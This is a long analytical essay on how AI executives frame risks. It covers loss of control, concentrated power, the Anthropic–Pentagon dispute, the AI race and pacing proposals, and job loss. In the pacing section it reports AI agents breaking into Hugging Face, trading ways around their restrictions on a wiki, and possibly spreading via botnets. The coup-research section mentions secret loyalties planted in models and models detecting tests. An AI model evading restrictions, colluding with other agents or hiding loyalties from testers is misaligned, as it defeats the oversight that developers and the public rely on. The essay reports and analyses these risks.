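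Outsiders know less about the models that matter most when companies use them internally without releasing them. In August, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used "heavily" for programming and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). The company had no plans to release it.

### Whether leaders still downplay loss of control

Altman and Amodei now give more weight to loss of control, which they previously ranked low or left out. In the autumn of 2026 both called for slower development, and Altman promoted his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. This was a large change for OpenAI, which had disbanded its mission alignment team that February, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

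Companies still often reassure the public about their own models. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. A month later Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. The two positions are compatible, because safeguards might be enough for today's models and too weak for the next ones. But they also let Anthropic warn of urgent danger without describing its own products as dangerous.

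A company can describe an incident calmly without downplaying it. A wrong setting did start the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and if Das is right that people exaggerate existential risk, a dry account of a testing error serves the public better than talk of rogue machines. But the company has to publish enough for others to judge. Anthropic did, and the details it published are the best evidence against its conclusion that the failure was mainly operational. Meta and Google are the clearest cases of downplaying by omission because they published too little.

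OpenAI went furthest in public, admitting that it had missed warnings in May that the outside investigators hadn't been free to examine. Staying silent would also have been hardest for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI said whose agents were responsible.

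## Concentrated power and who is named as the source of danger

The danger in a warning about concentrated power comes from whoever owns the AI system, whereas in a warning about loss of control it comes from the system itself. AI executives give very unequal attention to the possible owners, which could be a rival state, their own government or their own company.

### Whom the leaders blame

The leaders name six sources of danger: lone attackers, criminals, rival states, their own governments, AI companies and AI itself. The table is a rough judgment based on their main public statements.

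| Speaker | Names often | Names rarely | Own company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Terrorists, China, AI itself | AI companies; his own government, though in detail | Yes, as one AI company among several |
| Altman | A US adversary and criminals in 2025; AI itself and any overly powerful person, company or country in 2026 | His own government, except as one possible country | Only by implication |
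| Hassabis | Bad actors from individuals to rogue nations, AI itself | AI companies, mostly for carelessness or haste | Only as one of several leading developers |
| Zuckerberg | Rival laboratories that keep their best models | Lone attackers, hostile states, AI itself | Partly, since he says that he shouldn't decide alone |
| Musk | AI itself, developers who train it to lie | Criminals and states | Seldom; he presents xAI as the truthful alternative |

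AI executives can easily blame terrorists and hostile states because no customer or regulator will object. Blaming their own government is riskier, since it can buy their products or punish them. Amodei seems to be the only one of the five executives who has described at length what his own government might do.

Executives can also include their own companies in a general category without committing them to anything, as Altman did with the phrase "one person or company," which covers OpenAI. Amodei was more specific in his January 2026 essay, suggesting that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let single individuals use large amounts of computing power unaccountably, and not to use their products as propaganda.

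### Amodei's ranking of who might seize power

Amodei thinks AI could remove an old limit on tyranny. Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but swarms of armed drones would not. He also fears surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with a government, AI agents that use what they have learned about someone over years to change that person's opinions, and an AI strategist he calls a "virtual Bismarck."

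He then ranked the actors who might use these tools, "in order of severity":

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China combines advanced AI with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI, because AI needs so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards against turning its forces on its own people.
3. Undemocratic countries with large datacenters, which could seize them but mostly can't build frontier models.
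4. AI companies, which have the models, the expertise and millions of users, but not the legitimacy or infrastructure of a state.

Amodei almost certainly had the United States in mind for second place, though he doesn't name it. He ranks it first in the world in AI and illustrates the danger with American law. He wrote that recording every public conversation probably wouldn't violate the US Constitution, and that AI could turn the recordings into a picture of most citizens' loyalties. He still wants to arm democracies with AI, and compares them to an immune system that protects the body but can also attack it.

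The low position of AI companies is harder to defend. Amodei puts them there because they lack a state's infrastructure, which largely means soldiers, police and officials. But his main fear is that AI will make such people unnecessary, and if it does, a company's lack of them will matter less. He could reply that a company would still need weapons and factories, and that a government would notice it acquiring them. This reply justifies ranking companies below governments today, but it is weaker if companies gain influence through their products, as he thinks they could.

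In June, Amodei treated companies and governments more equally as sources of danger. He noted that the East India Company had taken on some functions of a state, and wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely be "fully entrusted" with AI.

In his September wording, Altman doesn't rank the possible holders of power, so he gives no reason to fear China more than a company in California. Zuckerberg's remedy is wide access to AI, and one of Amodei's proposals is similar. Amodei proposed that anyone facing adverse government action should have AI at least as capable as the government's, which resembles Zuckerberg's idea of a superintelligent lawyer for everyone. But Amodei would deny China the most advanced chips, so although he wants a balance of power between citizens and the state, he wants democracies to be stronger than their rivals.

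### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Amodei was already in private talks with his own government about these limits when he published the essay. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the talks. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

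On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Two days later Amodei refused publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

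Amodei gave different reasons for the two restrictions. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and noted that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. On autonomous weapons, he mostly argued that current AI isn't reliable enough, and he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense. His public refusal was less accusatory than his January essay, which warned that a handful of people might control a drone army without needing anyone else's cooperation.

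On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026), the US had previously given this designation only to companies from adversary nations, such as China's Huawei.

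Each side accused the other of wanting too much power. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's true aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues more mildly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military faces uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. The argument has some force, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A Pentagon official also said that at a December meeting, Anthropic had wanted the military to call it in real time for permission to make an exception.

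But a supplier has a veto only if the customer can't go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one. The restrictions were also purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, and couldn't alter it or shut it down once it was in use.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws against it.

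| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 26 | A federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, suspended the measures before her |
| April 8 | The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second law |
| August 27 | Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech |
| September 25 | The appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one |
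| October 13 | Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case |

The September ruling left Anthropic shut out of military contracts, although Lin had blocked the wider bans. By November 20, the full court hadn't decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

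The courts disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for what it said or for what it refused to sell. Lin concluded it was mainly for what Anthropic said. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute became public, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's statement. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator was still writing to Amodei that "we are very close here."

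The appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation. In its April order, the court said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). In September, the majority found it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of malice by the company and called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

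The government's one good argument about motive was that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment and was punished only after he refused a contract term. Lin answered that Anthropic had also restricted Claude's use for two years without punishment, and that the public argument was what had changed. Her account better explains why the measures were so harsh. If the Pentagon had only wanted a different supplier, it could have bought from one without forbidding its contractors to deal with Anthropic at all.

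Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about being associated with it. But in April the appeals court called the harm a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Lin's order in March had limited the immediate damage, so part of the loss remained a forecast.

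In the January essay, Amodei mentioned advice to stop criticizing government policy in case it led to unfavorable treatment. He replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been speaking up. The warning proved correct the next month. Other executives now have an obvious reason not to name their own government as a source of danger, so their silence is weak evidence of whether they fear it.

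### Whether a responsible actor must lead

Warnings about a rival's power often support an argument for building one's own. The argument is that powerful AI will give its owner overwhelming power and that somebody will build it soon. If responsible people hold back, dangerous people will get it first, so they should build it and stay ahead. Altman's 2025 fear that "a bad guy gets superintelligence first" implies this argument, and Amodei has made it at length on behalf of democracies.

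To support the claim about overwhelming power, Amodei wrote in June that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. Nuclear weapons can still let a weaker country deter a stronger one, but he wrote in January that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He wasn't sure that it could, but thought the stakes too high to rely on deterrence. His argument makes overwhelming power a serious possibility, which is enough to justify precautions but not every risk.

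The Pentagon dispute partly supports the claim that somebody else will step in. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military. Amodei dismissed that deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo, which leaked, and he apologized for it. Anthropic's refusal changed the Pentagon's supplier but didn't deprive it of frontier AI.

It is less clear that a dangerous actor would get there first. Amodei thinks China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in large numbers. If so, democracies can slow down somewhat and still get there first, and he has proposed using part of their lead to work on safety. The argument then supports staying ahead, but not going as fast as possible. Building first can also help a rival, because spies may steal the finished model, a risk Anthropic has acknowledged.

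A lead also wouldn't free people who already live under an autocracy. Amodei accepts that several countries might each have powerful AI, leaving none able to conquer the others but each able to repress its own population. He hopes a coalition of democracies could contain repressive governments and limit their abuses. That would take a large and lasting advantage, which other countries would have good reason to fear.

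The hardest premise to establish is that the responsible actor will remain responsible. Nearly everyone who wants power believes they would use it well, and a Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States. The best reply is that the two countries differ because American voters, courts and newspapers can restrain their government, as Lin's ruling did. But in the same dispute, the US government demanded that Anthropic remove its limits on domestic surveillance, and another court upheld part of the company's punishment for refusing.

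This reply rests the argument on checks rather than good intentions, so anyone who uses it should accept checks on themselves. Amodei has proposed several. He wants to ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and make those used abroad subject to court orders and legislation, perhaps with a legal panel or the courts holding an off switch. He would also stop the government from buying Americans' data in bulk for surveillance. For companies, he recommends more separation of powers than is usual, and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as an example.

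Even if every premise holds for countries, the conclusion doesn't follow for companies. A democratic lead over China doesn't require Anthropic to be ahead of Google, or OpenAI to be ahead of Anthropic. Each company would have to show that its American competitors are dangerous too, or that leading lets it set better rules for everyone.

The Pentagon dispute offers mixed evidence for that last claim. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but still refused Anthropic's terms. Yet in April, with the designation in place, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Mythos. Anthropic's lead kept the government talking to it but didn't secure the two restrictions it wanted.

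The argument also assumes that whoever builds powerful AI can control it. Who builds it first matters less as loss of control becomes more likely. Amodei acknowledges that taking time to make AI safe conflicts with staying ahead of authoritarian countries.

### Scenarios from research on coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, examines how a small group might use AI to take over a country. It identifies three main dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. People who build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty that would persist when others used it. A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and develop weapons.

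Amodei covers the first danger well with his example of a drone army that has too few "fingers on the button." His proposed promise about single individuals and computing power addresses part of the third, as does Zuckerberg's warning about laboratories that keep their best models to themselves. But both men write mostly about whole institutions, and a coup could begin with a few people inside one. For example, an executive could use a company's unreleased model without telling the board.

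Executives rarely mention the risk of secret loyalties, for which their own staff would be suspects. In the Pentagon dispute, government lawyers raised a similar concern, arguing that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance to reflect its own moral and policy judgments. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this, and noted that the military and outside cloud providers test each model before using it.

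Those tests are a real safeguard, but someone who planted a hidden loyalty in a model would try to make it appear only in real use, and some models can already detect when people are testing them. The government's suspicion was therefore reasonable in general, even though it had no evidence against Anthropic. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the same suspicion applies to any model the Pentagon buys instead.

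Wealth could also concentrate power without a coup. Amodei wrote that democracy depends on the economy needing ordinary people, and that if it stops needing them, a few very rich people could control policy through their influence. He compared John D. Rockefeller's fortune with Musk's, which he put at roughly $700 billion. Rockefeller's was about 2% of the US economy in its day, equivalent to about $600 billion now. Wealth could concentrate power this way without anyone breaking the law or commanding drones, so there may be no single moment when a court or an army could refuse to cooperate.

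## Competition among AI companies

Every AI company can argue that it must stay ahead because its competitors are less responsible. If they all act on that argument, they all move faster than any of them wants. Until September 2026, executives mentioned this danger much less often than bioweapons or loss of control. That month, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down.

### The race problem

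Suppose two companies, A and B, are close to building a much more capable model. Each can slow down to work on safety or keep racing. The numbers below are invented. A higher number means a better result for a company, counting both its profits and its chance of avoiding a disaster.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

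Companies A and B would both rather slow down together, for a payoff of 3 each, than race together, for 1 each. But A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company gains by breaking a promise to slow down, so somebody has to enforce the agreement.

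The problem is easier to solve if winning is worth less. Suppose that racing against a slower competitor has a payoff of only 2, because the winner ends up with a model it can't safely control. A now prefers to slow down if B does too, but A has to trust that B will. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 3p to A on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Slowing down is the better choice only when p is more than one half. Outside inspectors could then solve the problem without penalties by letting each company see what the other is doing.

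In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace.

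That September, Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence." Benton thought the researchers saw only two options, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). They could stop and let less conscientious people replace them, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm.

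### Why executives rarely named the race

When a chief executive warns that competition makes AI companies careless, the warning also applies to their own company, unlike a warning about terrorists, and it raises the question of why that company doesn't slow down. Executives usually answer that others would carry on. That may be true, but it also lets every company blame the rest.

Competition is not listed as a separate risk among Amodei's five, Hassabis's two or the two that Altman named in September 2026. This is reasonable, since racing does its damage by making other dangers worse. But the omission also keeps attention away from the one danger that the companies create just by competing.

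Hassabis was an early exception, speaking about the hazards of an AI race in February 2025. In January 2026, appearing with Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would require coordination. Amodei thought foreign rivals were the main obstacle. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he argued, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. Eight months later, Amodei was still asking for the government support that such an arrangement would need.

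Amodei's January essay also discussed the race, though not as a separate risk. He expected commercial competition to make it harder for companies to focus on autonomy risks, and he saw legislation as the only solution. Axios singled out his remarks about money as the bleakest in the essay. Amodei called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization has great difficulty restraining it at all.

### Amodei's essay of September 12

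Near the beginning of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that a commercial "race to the bottom" could make all the other risks more acute. Anthropic had tried to start a "race to the top" instead, in which companies compete on safety, but he no longer thought that investing in safety was enough. He argued that the industry also had to improve its models more slowly.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which alarmed him because he thought OpenAI's agents had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective." Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he argued that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have been catastrophic. On this basis, he warned that a swarm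 might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, using a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the break-in had happened to it. More evidence soon emerged that it wasn't an isolated event. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) describes how agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems had earlier left about 18,000 posts on a neglected German programmers' wiki, where they traded answers and ways around their restrictions. Researchers then found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used. Because all of these cases involve one company, the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google are better evidence that the problem is general, though Amodei called those incidents less severe.

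His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators, from organizations such as METR, would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished products and how it trains models. According to ABC News, they would have desks in Anthropic's offices, access badges and company laptops. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had far less access during their six days at OpenAI.

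Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison makes his plan sound slightly stricter than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there at its invitation. He also called on governments to require the same access at other frontier companies.

Franzen pointed out that the first step didn't slow Anthropic's own training. Evaluators can make each company more confident that the others are keeping their word (the probability p in the example above), but in September the companies had not agreed on a speed limit for evaluators to verify. Such a limit is part of the second step, for which the companies may need an antitrust waiver, because an agreement among competitors to hold back could violate antitrust law.

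He also explained that he hadn't supported a slowdown when people proposed one in 2023 because he thought the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

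Amodei added that coordinated pacing wouldn't sacrifice companies' commercial advantage or the United States' lead. This assurance makes his plan easier for companies to accept, and it also means that whoever is ahead when the limits begin can expect to stay ahead.

### Responses from the other leaders

Altman agreed within hours. He wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic" of recent discussions at OpenAI, and promised outside evaluators the same kind of access. This is a good example of the race to the top that Amodei describes, because a competitor promised to match a safety practice on the day Anthropic announced it.

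Musk wrote that "Dario is right." He had supported a slowdown before, in March 2023, when he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Four months later he launched xAI. Signing the letter and starting the company are easier to reconcile if he thought that nobody else would stop.

The early reports that named Altman and Musk as supporters didn't mention Hassabis. This is weak evidence that he disagreed, given what he had said in Davos. He also no longer ran Google DeepMind, so he couldn't commit it to anything.

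Zuckerberg openly disagreed. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him as writing that every lab has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to move at "the pace required to train its models safely." He was still arguing this on September 26, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

In effect, Zuckerberg rejects the numbers in the table. If customers abandon unsafe AI and courts punish its makers, a company loses little by slowing down alone, and there is no dilemma. Meta's delay of its Muse agent fits this view. But delaying one product for a few months probably hurts a company much less than slowing the research behind all its products.

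Jensen Huang of Nvidia took a similar position at a conference on September 15. He said that companies should pause if they find that a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can." Nvidia sells most of the chips used in AI, so it gains from a race whichever company wins.

At the same event, Amodei estimated that companies were getting only 5% or 10% of the possible value out of existing AI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. If Amodei is right, AI companies could all slow down and still have plenty to sell, which reduces the financial cost of a joint slowdown. This helps a company less if it slows down alone, because its customers can leave for a competitor with a newer model.

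### The UN Security Council session

On September 23, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council at a meeting convened by France. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, joined them by video. Amodei told the council that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly, and Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). Both also warned against letting one company or country hold too much of AI's power.

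Altman said that beating other companies was no reason to make rash decisions, and that he didn't believe OpenAI was "locked in a race" that forced it to make them. He said the company had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models since their first calls to pace frontier AI development.

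The timing of the releases made the calls for restraint harder to believe, because nobody outside the companies could tell a carefully paced release from a hurried one. The releases didn't break any promise, since Amodei had written that pacing doesn't mean halting technical progress, and the companies may have tested these models as carefully as they should have.

Altman's denial also weakens his case for cooperation. If OpenAI can slow down whenever safety requires it, then Zuckerberg is right that each company can set its own pace. The most plausible way to reconcile Altman's two positions is that a company can delay one release by itself but can't fall a year behind its competitors. Amodei came closer to admitting this. He promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary," but added that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company."

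He also told the council that Anthropic believed it had the best record in the industry for preventing these risks. Eight days earlier, at the conference where Huang spoke, he had said that it was tempting to call a competitor unsafe but more responsible to examine one's own record.

President Trump had told the UN the day before that the United States "rejects" attempts to regulate AI globally and that it led China "by a lot." A large lead would make it safer for the United States to slow down a little, though Trump drew the opposite conclusion. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development." China had also criticized the pacing proposal, calling it a "Cold War tactic," according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

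Altman replied that competing countries had come together before "in the face of a powerful new technology" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were telling governments that preventing disaster couldn't be left to the companies, and he agreed.

### Criticism of Anthropic

Some critics agree that the race is dangerous but object to AI companies proposing to manage it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom and wrote that a handful of unencumbered companies competing for customers and investors was "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes." But he doubted that the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was about to go public.

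Amodei can answer that most of his plan depends on governments. He and Altman told the UN that a few Silicon Valley companies shouldn't decide the rules alone. Karpf's point about Anthropic's lead is harder to answer, because a limit on every company's speed benefits the leading company even if its chief executive is sincere.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic listed its shares, the Center for AI Safety published a harsher attack, a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The Center had also organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Amodei signed. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the new statement's main charge, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and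 the physicist Max Tegmark, along with some people who want AI to develop faster. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally, which is probably their best evidence. Promising to pause whatever competitors do means accepting the 0 in the table if necessary, and Anthropic withdrew that promise seven months before asking everyone to slow down together. The decision fits Amodei's view that one company can't solve the problem alone, but it also shows that the race had already changed what Anthropic was willing to promise.

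Amodei addressed the same complaint on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, not building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. For example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

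Amodei conceded that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field." The Center's signatories made a similar complaint. They and Amodei disagree about whether Anthropic's good influence outweighs the acceleration, and his evidence that it does is mostly his own account of the company's record. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that leaves the judgment to Anthropic.

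In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticized Amodei's assumption that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly, which he thought Amodei asserted more than argued for. If the assumption is wrong, spreading good practices would make companies more careful without making their AI safe.

### What has happened since September

The first step of Amodei's plan is the furthest along. By the end of November, outside evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic, and the Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the White House and the industry, had recommended similar measures for other companies. On the third step, the United States and China had arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is much less than an agreement on speed.

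The November essay proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and general pacing of frontier AI development. Anthropic also started to slow some of its own work. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that it has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

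*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) had already proposed that a developer stop some of its work whenever a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers stop similar work. Anthropic's wait applies to every new frontier model, so it can begin without anyone agreeing that a model has failed a test. The disadvantage is that the wait will end after two weeks, whether or not researchers have learned that the model is safe.

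Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait. The gap is a rough measure of competitive pressure, since it compares what a worried company does alone with what it would accept if its competitors had to do the same. Some of the gap may have other causes, such as wanting to test the rule before making it stricter.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced these measures. This gives some support to Zuckerberg's claim that companies can afford to slow down by themselves, at least for a few weeks.

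No binding rule yet limits how fast companies may improve their models. The proposed law will have a better chance from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

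## Mass job loss

Amodei's proposals for slowing AI down are mostly about keeping it under control, but Anthropic has also suggested a slowdown to protect jobs. In June 2026 the company said that if US unemployment reached about 10%, it would support rules on how fast companies replace workers with AI. Altman and Jensen Huang don't expect job losses that severe. AI leaders disagree more openly about job loss than about bioweapons, and anyone can check their job forecasts against monthly government statistics.

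### When job loss counts as a catastrophe

Laid-off people usually find other work, and governments know how to pay them benefits in the meantime. Job loss comes close to being a catastrophic risk only if so much work disappears for so long that neither new jobs nor benefits are enough. Even then, it may not fit a definition based on vast economic loss, because the economy as a whole could be growing.

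Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, published in September 2026, illustrates this with three scenarios for the United States in 2030. In the most extreme one, AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself and unemployment reaches 11.9%, but the economy is about a third larger than it would be without AI. Workers as a group earn about $20 trillion, roughly the same as in the mildest scenario, while the owners of capital receive about $24 trillion instead of $14 trillion. The losses fall on the people whose work AI has replaced.

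Amodei comes closest to calling mass job loss a catastrophe when he describes the losses as permanent. In January 2026 he warned of a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay. He has also linked job loss on this scale to concentrated power.

### The forecasts and their revisions

| Date | Speaker | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Amodei | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years |
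| June 2025 | Hassabis | Job loss isn't his main worry |
| July 2025 | Altman | Whole classes of jobs will go, and new ones will come |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg | Some competitors want to automate all valuable work and leave people on a "dole" |
| May 2026 | Amodei | If AI does 90% of a job, people will do more of the other 10% |
| May 2026 | Altman | There will probably be no "jobs apocalypse" |
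| June 2026 | Huang | The idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs is "ridiculous" |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Lasting job loss may be an intrinsic property of AI |

After his first forecast, Amodei softened his tone in May 2026 and hardened it again in June, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

In May he appealed to the Jevons paradox, the idea that people may use more of a resource in total when technology lets them use it more efficiently. Suppose a company's 100 analysts each write one report a week, and AI then lets each of them write ten. They all keep their jobs if customers want 1,000 reports a week, but the company needs only 30 of them if customers want 300. The argument also assumes that AI can't do the last 10% of the job. Amodei questioned that assumption in June, when he wrote that AI replicates human thinking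 so broadly that it might cause lasting job loss whatever anyone does.

In London, days after Amodei's first forecast, Hassabis named his usual two risks instead of job loss. He ranked job loss below other dangers but did not deny it. He expects AI to create better jobs than it destroys, but even if it does, the people who lose the old jobs may not get the new ones.

Altman was much vaguer than Amodei. He told the Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that "no one knows what happens next." He expected doctors, lawyers and programmers to get more done with AI, and thought people would still want to talk to a human doctor. He said past predictions of the end of work had failed because people "seem to want unlimited stuff." His forecast is very hard to prove wrong, because whole classes of jobs could disappear with unemployment at either 4% or 14%.

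In May 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a conference held by an Australian bank that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong," according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). He added that the danger might still come.

Altman's explanation was that people care about dealing with other people. He had let an AI system answer some of his messages, then gone back to answering them himself. His experience is weak evidence about entry-level jobs, because people may want a personal reply from the head of OpenAI without caring who prepares their spreadsheet.

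Amodei had predicted the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, which is far fewer than half of all jobs, so Huang's remark, reported in The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026), doesn't address his prediction. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman also retreated that June from a claim about automating white-collar work.

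Musk expects the biggest change but makes it sound pleasant. By July 2026 he was saying that work would become optional, more like a hobby, according to the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology. That is good news only if people who no longer earn wages get a share of the income that AI produces.

### The labor market in 2026

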